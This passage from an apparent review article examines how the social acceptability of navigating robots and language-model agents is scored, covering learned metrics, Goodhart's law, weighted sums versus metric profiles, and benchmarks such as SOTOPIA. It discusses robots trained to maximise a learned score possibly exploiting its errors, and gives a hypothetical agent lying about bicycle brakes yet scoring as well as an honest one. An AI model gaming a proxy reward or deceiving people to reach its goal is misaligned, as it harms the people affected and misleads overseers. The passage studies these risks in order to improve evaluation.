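These differences are sensible, and no metric based on distance alone could produce them. They show that SN26 responds to context, but not that it responds by the right amount, because nobody rated these runs. People might well want a robot to hurry to a fire and still be angry if it brushed past them at 1.6 m/s. The four tasks are also unusually distinct, so context could matter a great deal for a fire and very little for most of the test runs, which would fit the small effects in the table.

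### Overall quality and acceptability

A high SN26 score means the raters would probably have called the run good overall, but the people in the scene may not have found it acceptable. Reaching the goal strongly affects the score, so a robot that gives up its trip to let a wheelchair user through could lose points for behaviour that everyone present appreciated.

The raters watched videos from above, where close passes seem less disturbing than they do to a pedestrian. The network has even less information than the raters, because its inputs don't include which way people are facing, who is talking to whom, or whether the robot passed in front of someone or behind. Driving between two people in conversation could therefore get the same score as driving between two strangers with their backs turned. SocNav1 did include interactions, so SN26 lost some social detail when it moved to whole runs.

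As with minimum distance, a robot can score better by making someone jump aside, because none of the metric's inputs record that the person had to change course.

The dataset is also narrow. In every task, the robot goes to a place indoors, so SN26's training data includes no handovers, in which the robot has to come close to a person. The researchers describe their dataset as a proof of concept and invite others to add to it. More raters and tasks would fix some of these problems, but supplying the missing information about people would require new inputs.

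### Training a robot to maximise a learned score

Developers could also use a learned metric to train controllers, by rewarding them for high scores. The SN26 paper suggests this but does not pursue it, and nobody seems to have published a test of a robot trained to maximise SN26. SN26's accuracy on recorded runs is limited evidence of how such a robot would behave, because training would produce new kinds of runs.

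Let $s(\tau)$ be the score people would give to trajectory $\tau$, and $e(\tau)$ the model's error. The predicted score is

$$\hat{s}(\tau) = s(\tau) + e(\tau)$$

A program that searches for the highest predicted rating $\hat{s}$ will find trajectories that people like, but also ones that the model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is used as a target.

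Suppose SN26 gives 0.85 to a pass at 0.41 m, just outside the smallest intrusion threshold, and people would give it 0.50. If one test run in 200 contains such a pass, the mistake adds less than 0.002 to the mean absolute error, too little for anyone to notice. But a robot trained to maximize the score might pass everybody at that distance.

The closest published experiment used an older learned score. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, a simulator for training robots, rewarded a robot with 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision. At every other step, the reward was

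$$\beta\,(d_{t-1}-d_t) + \delta\,(q_t - 1)$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal and $q_t$ is a learned rating of that moment, from 0 for extreme disturbance to 1 for none. The constants $\beta$ and $\delta$ set the weights of progress and disturbance. For comparison, the researchers trained other robots with a hand-crafted penalty for coming within 0.6 m of a person. They tested each robot in 100 episodes. Learned discomfort is the total of the learned penalties, so values nearer zero are better.

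| Scene | Penalty used in training | Learned discomfort | Hit a person | Hit anything | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Hand-crafted | −5.5 | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One person | Learned | −2.4 | 2% | 6% | 26% |
| Seven people | Hand-crafted | −17.8 | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| Seven people | Learned | −4.6 | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Seven people, changing groups | Hand-crafted | −22.4 | 1% | 13% | 53% |
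| Seven people, changing groups | Learned | −5.4 | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Training on the learned score improved that score in every scene. But in the second scene, the robot hit people in six episodes instead of none and spent slightly more time within 0.45 m of them. This combination is consistent with Goodhart's law.

This is weak evidence that the robot was exploiting errors in the score. The comparison robot ran out of time in half its episodes, and a robot that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit someone. When groups changed during the episode, the robot using the learned score did better on nearly every measure, including overall collisions.

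The drop in learned discomfort is also smaller than it looks, because the penalties add up over time and the robots trained on the learned score finished sooner in the two crowded scenes. In the last scene, total discomfort fell by 76 percent, but average discomfort per step fell by only about 41 percent. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the learned reward made robots more socially compliant, but they did not ask people to rate the results.

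*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning social preferences for robots in crowds, since pedestrians' complex movements make it hard to design a good reward by hand. Any such method needs new human ratings after training, because errors in the learned score can't be detected from the score itself.

Improving a plausible proxy can also fail to improve the outcome it stands for, even when no system exploits the proxy. In the study by Stratton and colleagues, more accurate motion prediction brought no detectable gain in comfort and was associated with people reaching fewer goals per second at both sites.

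### Three ratings from the person being guided

SEAN Together, the virtual-reality dataset by Zhang and colleagues, has separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how competent the guiding robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. The robot alternated between 40 seconds of efficient guiding and 20 seconds of either spinning on the spot or heading the wrong way. The researchers asked for ratings four seconds before and eight seconds after each change. The final version of their study appeared in 2025 as *Predicting Human Perceptions of Robot Performance during Navigation Tasks*.

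Both people and programs had difficulty predicting the exact rating. Online observers saw a map of everyone's movements, a rendering of the participant's face, or both. Those who saw both guessed the exact competence rating 42 percent of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 52 percent of the time. Observers predicted poorly from faces alone, and adding faces to the map helped them only a little. This is encouraging for computed metrics, because trajectories are much easier to record than facial expressions.

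Predictions improved when the researchers asked only whether a rating was low or high. The usual measure for this is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of positive predictions that are correct and $R$ is the share of actual positives that the model finds. Two papers from 2026 report better results than the random forest's. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* uses a small network of cause-and-effect links, which the researchers drew by hand. Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, first train a model to compress the movements of everyone in a scene, and then use the compressed version to predict each rating.

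| Predictions by | Competence | Clear intention | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random forest, virtual reality | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Random forest, real robot | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Causal model | 0.78 | 0.75 | Not predicted |
| Tsoi and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For competence, Zhang and colleagues separated ratings of 1 and 2 from the rest, while the causal study put 3 with the low ratings. A model with little skill can also get a high F1 score. Judging from the causal model's published accuracy, a model that labeled every sample "high" would score roughly 0.57 for competence and 0.65 for intention. The causal model's 0.75 for intention is a modest improvement on that.

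For the real-robot row, 45 passers-by at Yale University followed a robot and gave 235 sets of ratings. Both random-forest rows and the causal model's row come from tests on people whose ratings were not in the model's training data, which is a harder test than SN26 has had.

Separate ratings take more work to collect, and collecting SEAN Together took months. *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to predict ratings from fewer examples. This may work less well for some ratings than for others. With a tenth of the labels, the model by Tsoi and colleagues still scored 0.74 for competence and 0.70 for intention, but only 0.55 for surprise.

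Each pair of these three ratings had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and a single factor accounted for 77 percent of their variation. It would therefore be reasonable to combine them, since one rating would have preserved most of the information. But the correlations may be high because this robot's failures were so blatant. A guide that spins on the spot seems incompetent, surprising and unclear all at once. The ratings might diverge more for robots that all reach the goal sensibly.

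The causal study left out surprise because surprising behaviour can be good or bad. A robot that unexpectedly stops to let someone through is surprising in a good way, but a merged score would have to count surprise as either a fault or a merit.

### Steering toward one rating

The causal study then used its competence predictions to change the robot's behaviour. When the model predicted low competence, a program searched for the smallest change in movement that would raise the predicted chance of a high rating above 90 percent. It considered only combinations of movements that appeared more than five times in the data. This limit should reduce the risk of exploiting the model's errors, because it excludes behaviour for which the model had little data.

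New raters then watched the original and altered movements from above and rated competence on a scale from 1 to 5. In ten scenes where the model had correctly predicted low competence, 40 people gave the original movements an average of 1.96 and the altered ones 3.59. In ten scenes where it had wrongly predicted low competence, another 40 people gave averages of 2.69 and 3.42. The paper describes the first increase as 83 percent, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1, so 1.6 points is clearer.

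These results are better evidence than a rise in the model's own score, but the raters were guessing what the follower would think, and the original behaviour was often easy to improve. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered robot headed for a wall. Requiring a minimum number of examples could not have prevented this, because the model has no information about walls.

The problem recurred on a real robot. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) let a version of the same model take over whenever it predicted low competence. Predicted competence rose from 25 to 65 percent at corners and from 74 to 88 percent around obstacles, but fell from 93 to 81 percent on straight runs. The robot sometimes moved close to or toward walls. The model had agreed well with the researchers' own labels for 57 stretches of ordinary driving, but nobody rated the new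 behaviour, so its only competence scores came from the model that had guided it.

Both studies adjusted the robot's movements using competence alone. A robot that heads more directly for its goal may seem more competent to the person following it but less considerate to others in the corridor. Separate ratings for each quality would let researchers check for such side effects, for instance whether the altered movements also made the robot's intentions clearer. SN26 could support the same check if raters answered several questions about each run and its network had several outputs instead of one.

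## What is gained and lost when measures are combined

Developers who measure a robot's behaviour in several ways still have to decide which controller is better, and the measures often rank controllers differently. Wang and colleagues trained four controllers under identical conditions and tested each in 2,000 simulated encounters with crowds. Lower figures are better in every column except the first.

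| Controller | Successful runs | Time to goal | Intrusion within 0.2 m | Combined time for everyone | Average squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 93.5% | 6.65 s | 0.40 | 154 s | 5.6 |
| GA3C-CADRL | 95.3% | 7.63 s | 0.15 | 152 s | 10.9 |
| OM-SARL | 93.3% | 7.15 s | 0.30 | 143 s | 9.8 |
| RGL | 94.3% | 6.61 s | 0.53 | 138 s | 9.2 |

CADRL moved most smoothly, GA3C-CADRL intruded least and succeeded most often, and RGL was fastest, both for the robot and for everyone combined. Wang and colleagues suggest GA3C-CADRL for caring for older people, where a robot should be considerate, and RGL for delivering parcels. A single score would rank the four methods using weights that somebody chose, while a profile, which keeps the measures separate, would let whoever needs the robot choose the weights.

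### The case for one score

A hospital that buys delivery robots has to choose a controller. If it picks RGL over GA3C-CADRL, it has in effect decided that saving a second per trip is worth the extra intrusion, even if no one wrote that down. A score with published weights makes that judgment explicit, so other people can dispute it.

There is a good argument for stating weights, but a hospital only needs weights for its own corridors. A courier company can apply different weights to the same table of scores. Neither can recover the individual scores from a total that somebody else calculated.

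Training is another reason to combine measures. A program that learns by trial and error needs a numeric reward for each action, as Karwowski and colleagues point out, so the designer has to merge the goals somehow. But a team can train a robot on one combined score and still test it on several separate measures, which also helps to catch a robot that has learned to exploit errors in its reward.

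Probably the strongest argument for a single score comes from *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. Researchers choose the metrics they think are relevant, often without considering trade-offs, and the paper warns that benchmarking can be "biased to suit specific research narratives". Wang and colleagues likewise found papers that promised socially conforming navigation but mainly tested efficiency.

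Suppose a researcher compares their controller with an equally good one on 20 independent measures, and each measure has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant advantage for the researcher's controller. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Overlap between real measures lowers this chance, but researchers can often choose the thresholds too, which raises it.

People who prefer profiles can answer that a fixed set of measures, declared in advance, solves this problem without combining them, because authors who must report every measure can't leave out unfavorable results. Wang and colleagues propose such a set, along with seven standard scenarios, and Francis and colleagues recommend a list of about 20 metrics. Authors who report a single score can still make their results look better if they can choose its weights.

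A fixed list of measures also has weaknesses. Authors can still put their best result in the abstract, unless they have to name their main measure in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Readers will weigh the measures in their own ways, and nobody can inspect those weights. A list can also underrate some robots. Francis and colleagues note that standard metrics ignore lights and speech, so a robot that announces itself before passing can look less socially capable than it is.

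Supporters of a single score can also point to success weighted by path length (SPL), which is widely accepted in ordinary robot navigation and has given researchers a common yardstick. SPL is average path efficiency, measured against the shortest possible path, with failed runs counted as zero. But it doesn't distinguish a robot that fails half its runs and takes the shortest path in the rest from one that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary. Both score 0.5, though the difference would matter to a hospital buying a robot.

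### The case for a profile

Statisticians have had much the same dispute about ranking countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, describes two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts attention. Non-aggregators would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

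The most basic objection to combining a robot's scores into a total is that some harms aren't offset by good performance elsewhere. If a robot runs over a visitor's foot while making a quick delivery, the speed helps someone else but does nothing for the visitor. Francis and colleagues give a milder example in which a passer-by mostly cares about not being made uncomfortable, while someone waiting to be handed an object wants to know more about how the robot is moving.

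This objection is hard to apply without exception, though, because any moving robot has some chance of hitting someone. If no benefit could justify a slightly higher chance, the robot would have to stay parked. People accept this kind of trade-off whenever they set a speed limit above zero. The objection is more convincing against unlimited trade-offs, in which enough speed or smoothness can make up for any number of collisions.

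The right weights also depend on the setting. Francis and colleagues contrast a warehouse, where speed may matter most, with a restaurant, where a hurrying robot could be unnerving. They add that the right weights might change during a single trip as the robot meets different people. Karwowski and colleagues would like robots to adjust the weights to the context, but they expect that finding the right adjustments would take extensive user studies and that hand-tuning would be infeasible.

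Differences between settings don't rule out all single scores, because a score can take the setting as an input, as SN26 does. But a score needs evidence from each kind of place where people intend to use it. A total that uses the same weights everywhere is much harder to defend.

Finally, a total doesn't show an engineer what to fix. The OECD handbook warns that a composite can disguise serious failings, and describes publishing the components as a remedy. In one of its examples, an index of technological achievement, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. On patents, however, Finland scores 19 and Japan 100, while on university enrolment in science and engineering, Finland scores 100 and Japan 36. The two countries would need very different policies to raise their totals.

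A combined score is easy to split into the contribution of each measure when it is a sum, but harder when it is learned, because the effect of one input can then depend on all the others.

### How measures compensate for one another

The usual way to combine measures is a weighted sum. If $x_i$ is a controller's result on measure $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that measure, the total is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

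A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, both average 6.

Multiplying the results instead of adding them makes it harder for high scores to compensate for low ones. The geometric mean of the four scores is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. Multiplying also gives more weight to improvements in low scores. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 percent, while raising one of the second country's from 6 to 7 adds only 4 percent. A team whose controller had one very poor result would therefore gain most by improving that result.

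In a weighted sum, the weights are rates of exchange between measures, as the OECD handbook points out, though people tend to think of them as measures of importance. If safety has a weight of 0.4 and smoothness 0.2, a two-point gain in smoothness makes up for a one-point loss in safety, however unsafe or jerky the robot already is. Anyone setting weights would do better to ask whether that exchange is acceptable than how important safety is.

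Overlapping measures distort the weighting of a combined score. If a score includes minimum distance, time in the personal zone and time to collision, each with a modest weight, closeness to people may count for more than anyone intended. The OECD handbook advises checking for such correlations, but not automatically reducing the weights of correlated measures. Its example is the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in one dataset but arguably describe different things. Similarly, a robot's distance from people and its time to collision are often correlated, but only time to collision reflects how fast the gap is closing.

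### A narrow turn scored in different ways

There are at least four alternatives to a plain weighted sum:

- Minimum thresholds followed by a ranking: exclude every controller that falls short on some measure, then rank the rest.
- Strict priority order: compare controllers on the most important measure, and use the next one only to break a tie.
- Pareto dominance: count one controller as better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.
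- A profile with distributions: report each measure separately, show how it varied between runs, and leave any ranking to the reader.

The narrow-turn scenario in the study by Trepella and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. The robot had to turn into a passage while a person was coming out of it. These are the success rates and average ratings:

| Controller | Success | Safety | Friendliness | Naturalness | Foresight | Mean rating |
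|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 100% | 2.60 | 2.30 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| DWA with nearness cost | 100% | 3.20 | 3.10 | 2.40 | 3.50 | 3.05 |
| DWA with social-work cost | 20% | 3.62 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| MPPI | 60% | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| MPPI with nearness cost | 60% | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| MPPI with social-work cost | 100% | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
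| ORCA | 20% | 3.38 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 2.44 |
| Social force model | 80% | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.45 |

With only five runs per controller, the figures are better for showing how the methods work than for deciding which controller to buy.

With equal weights, plain DWA beats DWA with the social-work cost by 2.70 to 2.38. Naturalness accounts for the whole lead, since it contributes 0.53 points in plain DWA's favour and safety contributes 0.26 against. Now let safety have a weight of $w$ while the other three ratings share the rest equally. The totals are

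$$2.60w + 2.73(1-w) \quad\text{and}\quad 3.62w + 1.96(1-w)$$

for plain DWA and for DWA with the social-work cost. They are equal when $w$ is about 0.43, and above that the order reverses. At a weight of 0.5, DWA with the social-work cost wins by 2.79 to 2.67.

The ranking reverses when one point of safety counts as much as about 2.3 points of naturalness. Reasonable people could set the rate higher or lower, particularly if the robot is heavy. If all sets of four weights are equally likely, plain DWA wins with about 74 percent of them, so its lead is fairly robust but far from certain.

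Using a geometric mean moves the reversal to a safety weight of about 0.55, because the very low naturalness rating lowers the combined score more. The result also depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If the scale had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the naturalness rating of 1.00 would have been 0. The geometric mean would then have been 0 at any safety weight below 1, so DWA with the social-work cost could not have come out ahead.

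None of these totals includes whether the robot arrived. DWA with the social-work cost usually stopped in the corner, which may be partly why people thought it was safe. A minimum success rate of 80 percent excludes it whatever the weights. The same threshold changes the overall winner:

| Method | Better version of DWA | Best of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Plain | Plain MPPI |
| Half the weight on safety | Social-work cost | Plain MPPI |
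| At least 80% success, then equal weights | Plain | MPPI with social-work cost |
| Strict priority: safety first | Social-work cost | Plain MPPI |
| Strict priority: success, then safety | Plain | MPPI with social-work cost |
| Pareto dominance on the four ratings | Undecided | Undecided between plain MPPI and MPPI with social-work cost |

Thresholds prevent a controller from making up for frequent failures with good ratings, but they are only as reliable as the data. A controller with a true success rate of 80 percent has a 26 percent chance of succeeding in three or fewer of five runs and being unfairly excluded.

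Thresholds on social measures can also be too rigid. Karwowski and colleagues argue against treating social rules as hard constraints, because a robot may need to come very close to someone who has fainted. A limit on collisions is much easier to justify than a limit on closeness, because a collision is rarely desirable.

A strict priority order lets small differences decide the ranking. With safety first, DWA with the social-work cost ranks above the social force model because it scores 3.62 on safety against 3.40, even though its naturalness rating is 2.5 points lower. Averages hardly ever tie exactly, so the lower priorities rarely affect the result.

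Treating small differences as ties can produce a circular ranking. Suppose that safety ratings within 0.3 points count as equal and naturalness breaks the tie. ORCA then beats DWA with the social-work cost, which beats DWA with the nearness cost because their safety ratings are 0.42 points apart. But DWA with the nearness cost beats ORCA, so none of the three is best.

Pareto dominance compares controllers without weights, and here it narrows the choice from eight controllers to two. Plain MPPI and MPPI with the social-work cost each dominate the other six on the four ratings, so one of these two would rank first under any set of positive weights. Plain MPPI is rated higher for safety and MPPI with the social-work cost is rated higher for friendliness, so choosing between them requires a judgment about what matters.

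Dominance becomes less useful as measures are added, because a controller needs to do well on only one of them to avoid being dominated. If we add the six computed metrics that Trepella and colleagues tabulated to the four ratings, six of the eight controllers are undominated. One of these is ORCA, which finished only one run and had poor ratings, but kept farther from people than most of the other controllers.

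### Units and ranks

Ratings share a scale, but researchers have to rescale seconds and metres before combining them, often by giving the worst controller in the comparison 0 and the best 1. Each controller's combined score then depends on which other controllers are in the comparison.

In the narrow turn, plain MPPI took 15.26 seconds and kept an average distance of 0.50 m, while MPPI with the social-work cost took 16.52 seconds and kept 0.52 m. With time and distance weighted equally and all eight controllers included, the version with the social-work cost scores higher, 0.640 to 0.634. Leaving out the two controllers that finished only one run narrows the ranges of both measures, and plain MPPI then scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80, although neither controller's results have changed. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way.

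Using ranks instead of values removes the units, but still requires choosing a method to combine them. In an example from the OECD handbook, 21 indicators rank four countries. Country a comes first on the most indicators. Country b wins if each country gets points for its place on every indicator. Country c wins if the countries are compared in pairs, since it ranks above each of the others on a majority of indicators. The handbook connects this with Arrow's impossibility theorem and concludes that no aggregation rule can be perfect.

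### Combining results from different scenarios

Averaging over scenarios is also a way of combining measures, though it is easy to overlook. These are the mean ratings of the same two versions of DWA in all eight of Trepella and colleagues' scenarios:

| Scenario | Plain DWA | DWA with social-work cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Overtaking | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Two people crossing from the same side | 3.02 | 3.15 |
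| Two people crossing from opposite sides | 2.90 | 2.12 |
| Three people crossing | 3.42 | 3.30 |
| Narrow turn | 2.70 | 2.38 |
| Mixed | 2.30 | 3.70 |
| Curious person | 3.07 | 2.33 |
| Average | 2.86 | 2.87 |

The controllers' averages are nearly equal, but their scores differ by one point in corridor passing and by 1.4 points in the mixed scenario. A building with long corridors and one with many crossings might need different controllers, which the averages don't show.

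Computed metrics are even harder to combine across scenarios. The average distance between robot and person ranged from 1.80 to 2.30 m across controllers in corridor passing, and from 0.36 to 0.83 m in the narrow turn. Because of the layout, even the controller that stayed closest in the corridor kept more than twice as far from the person as any controller did in the turn.

Karwowski and colleagues call for "absolute" metrics, which researchers could compare across scenarios. They don't propose one, and such a metric would probably need to account for how much room the robot had. Absolute metrics would make results easier to reproduce and transfer, but they wouldn't require a single score. A profile could contain five separate measures, each comparable across scenarios.

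### What to report

Francis and colleagues recommend reporting a set of traditional, learned and surveyed metrics, with both step-by-step and whole-task values. They want authors to state parameters such as distance thresholds, and to include histograms or other information about distributions, because a single average can be misleading. For example, one robot might pass people at 0.80 m in all ten of its runs, while another passes at 0.85 m in nine and 0.35 m in the tenth. Both average 0.80 m, although the second robot once came close enough to frighten someone.

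Their recommendation leaves room for single scores. They think metrics that predict a person's overall rating are arguably the most desirable kind, but that none available when they wrote suited every application. They also concede that specific metrics, though valuable for finding a controller's flaws, can be hard to use for comparing very different algorithms. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, which shares several authors with their guidelines, expresses the hope that a larger dataset will eventually make learned scores the standard for benchmarking.

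A full set of metrics can be too long to use. Twenty metrics for eight controllers in eight scenarios produce 1,280 figures, before any histograms. Most readers would look at a few and form an overall impression, which combines them informally. It is probably better to declare a few main measures in advance, set minimum standards for collisions and arrival, and put everything else in an appendix or a public dataset.

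Authors who also want to publish a total can follow the OECD handbook's advice to explain the weights, try plausible alternatives and show how far the ranking changes. For the two versions of DWA in the narrow turn, that would mean reporting the mean ratings of 2.70 and 2.38 and the safety weight of 0.43 at which the order reverses. The success rates of 100 and 20 percent belong beside them, because a buyer who saw only the ratings could choose a robot that usually gets stuck in the corner.

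## Scoring the social acceptability of AI agents

Some robots now take directions from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Other language-model agents have no body and fill in web forms, send messages or negotiate for their users. Both kinds affect people who never asked for their help. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, argue that success should include comfort, perceived safety, legibility and acceptance as well as efficiency, but note that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate these systems. Most tests so far score what a model writes, because there is often no trajectory to measure.

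### One reference answer or several acceptable actions

A typical navigation test shows the model a picture from a robot's camera and asks what the robot should do. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, compared models' answers with one reference answer per picture, written by a person. One of their measures is sentence similarity. A program turns the two answers into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, that represent their meaning, and calculates

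$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Another measure, action accuracy, is the share of answers that recommend exactly the same action as the reference. The test set had 60 pictures.

| Model | Sentence similarity | Matching actions out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.664 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.672 | 27 |
| Small model, three components trained | 0.744 | 23 |
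| Small model, two components trained | 0.756 | 24 |
| Small model, one component trained | 0.780 | 26 |
| Social-LLaVA | 0.784 | 29 |
| Small model with added preference training | 0.814 | 33 |

The last model did best on both measures, so similarity has some value. But three of the trained models wrote answers much closer to the references than GPT-4o's and still matched slightly fewer actions. The differences in actions are only one to four pictures, too few to show that GPT-4o chose better. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn the annotators' phrasing without learning to choose the same actions. "The robot should continue" and "The robot should stop" differ by only one word but describe opposite actions. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) also found that training greatly improved text similarity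 but did little for action accuracy.

Action accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it can count an acceptable action as wrong. In one of the failures that Xiao and colleagues describe, the model recommended stopping and the reference was to turn left slowly, but both might have been fine. If every scene had two equally acceptable actions, a model that picked between them at random would never make a mistake, yet it would match a single reference only half the time. The models in the table matched between 38 and 55 percent of the references, and these scores don't show how many of the mismatches were bad choices.

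In *MAction-SocialNav*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored answers against a set of acceptable actions. Their robot has six options: stop, turn left or right, or move forward, forward-left or forward-right. For each picture, annotators removed the actions that would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, then ranked the rest first by social norms and then by efficiency. The researchers trained a small model on 710 pictures and tested it on 79 others. They also tested GPT-4o and a version of Claude on those 79 pictures, without training either.

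| Model | First choice acceptable | Every listed action acceptable | Share of listed actions that were unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 of 79 | 0 of 79 | 64% |
| Claude | 45 of 79 | 2 of 79 | 67% |
| Trained model | 60 of 79 | 47 of 79 | 26% |

The untrained models probably did better than the middle column suggests. Their prompt told them to list every action the robot could execute, but the annotators included "stop" only when it was necessary or as a fallback, a rule the prompt didn't mention. A robot can nearly always stop, so a model that followed the prompt literally would often have listed "stop" when it counted as wrong. The trained model could learn the rule from its 710 examples. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

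The study has five metrics, but two of them are the same measure on different scales. One is the share of listed actions that are unacceptable, $E$. Another subtracts that share from the acceptable share, which gives

$$(1-E) - E = 1 - 2E$$

For the trained model, $E$ is 0.264, which implies 0.472 for the other metric. The published figure is 0.473, which matches apart from rounding. For GPT-4o, $E$ is 0.642, which implies −0.284, but the published figure is −0.424. GPT-4o also scores better than Claude on one of these two metrics and worse on the other, which cannot happen if both are calculated from the same answers. Perhaps the program treated some malformed answers differently in the two calculations.

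None of the five metrics uses the annotators' ranking. The closest one gives an acceptable action a weight of 6 if the model ranks it first, 5 if second and so on, then divides the total by the number of acceptable actions. If the annotators ranked stopping above moving forward but accepted both, a model that reverses the two gets the same score. The maximum score also varies, from 6 when only one action is acceptable to 3.5 when all six are, so an average over many scenes partly reflects how many actions were acceptable in each.

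Accepting several actions is still fairer than accepting only one, and it makes the remaining errors more informative. The trained model listed only acceptable actions in 27 of the 29 easy scenes but in just 6 of the 21 difficult ones, which had more people, obstacles or possible routes.

Neither kind of scoring accounts for how long the model takes to answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o took about 3.2 seconds per picture. In that time, a person walking at 1 m/s and a robot approaching at 0.5 m/s would get 4.8 m closer, so advice that suited the picture could be wrong by the time the robot acted on it. Cai and colleagues recommend leaving the moment-to-moment driving to a faster controller, which reuses the model's latest advice until the next answer arrives. Researchers would have to return to studying trajectories and the people in the corridor to judge how acceptable that combination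 is.

### Questions about a scene

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand what is happening around a robot, rather than asking them what the robot should do. It used 60 clips, each 2.5 seconds long, from recordings of robots that people had steered through crowds, with an average of 6.65 people in each scene. Its 4,968 multiple-choice questions covered where people were, how they were moving, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, using the same numbered camera images and overhead maps as the models.

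The people often disagreed, so the researchers did not pick one correct answer. The probability of agreement is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions. A second version divides this share by the share who gave the most common answer:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \frac{s_q}{h_q}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_q$ is the share of people who agree with the model on question $q$, and $h_q$ is the share who chose the most common answer. Suppose three out of five people think that a pedestrian is giving way to the robot and two disagree. A model that gives the minority answer scores 0.4 on the first measure and 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, on the second. If all five people agree and the model gives a different answer, it scores zero on both. The second measure therefore penalizes a model less for missing the most common answer when people are divided than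 when they mostly agree.

Munje and colleagues called the best model's agreement with people encouraging, but the model did worse than both a simpler rule-based method and the human consensus. The comparison with that method is more informative, because no model could have beaten the consensus, which the researchers defined as the most common human answer to each question. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so newer ones may have overtaken the rule-based method. Researchers still use the questions, and Tsoi and colleagues tested their compressed descriptions of movement on them in 2026.

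*EgoNormia* (2025) also tests understanding of physical social norms, using first-person video. A model needs this understanding to behave well, but the understanding does not guarantee good behaviour. For example, a model could correctly answer that a pedestrian is giving way and then advise the robot to take advantage.

### Conversations with seven ratings

For agents without a body, the most developed attempt to keep social qualities apart is *SOTOPIA* (2023), a simulated environment for social interaction. Two language models each play a character with a private goal, such as getting a good price, and interact through speech, gestures and actions. People and GPT-4 then rate how each agent did on seven dimensions:

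- whether it achieved its goal
- whether it behaved believably for its character
- what it learned
- whether it kept its secrets
- what the encounter did to its relationships
- whether it kept to social rules and the law
- what it gained financially or materially

An agent's score for achieving its goal runs from 0 to 10. Its score for social rules runs from −10 to 0, so it can lose points by breaking a rule but can't earn any by following one.

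The overall score is the plain average of the seven dimension scores, so a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another. Suppose one agent sells a used bicycle by lying about the brakes, and gets 9 for its goal and −5 for social rules. Another admits the fault, has to accept a low offer, and gets 4 for its goal and 0 for social rules. If their other ratings are the same, the two agents get the same overall score.

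Later studies have kept the seven dimensions but focus on only some of them. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) focus mainly on the goal and overall scores. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows agents through a long series of encounters, focuses on the goal and believability scores because the others barely changed between encounters. The main results in all three papers don't show whether the agents broke social rules.

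Steady scores for social rules could mean that the agents behaved well throughout, that the scenarios gave them little temptation to misbehave, or that the judge missed violations. Testing the judge on conversations with known violations would help distinguish these explanations, but measuring the same dimension more often would not.

### A false tip to the police

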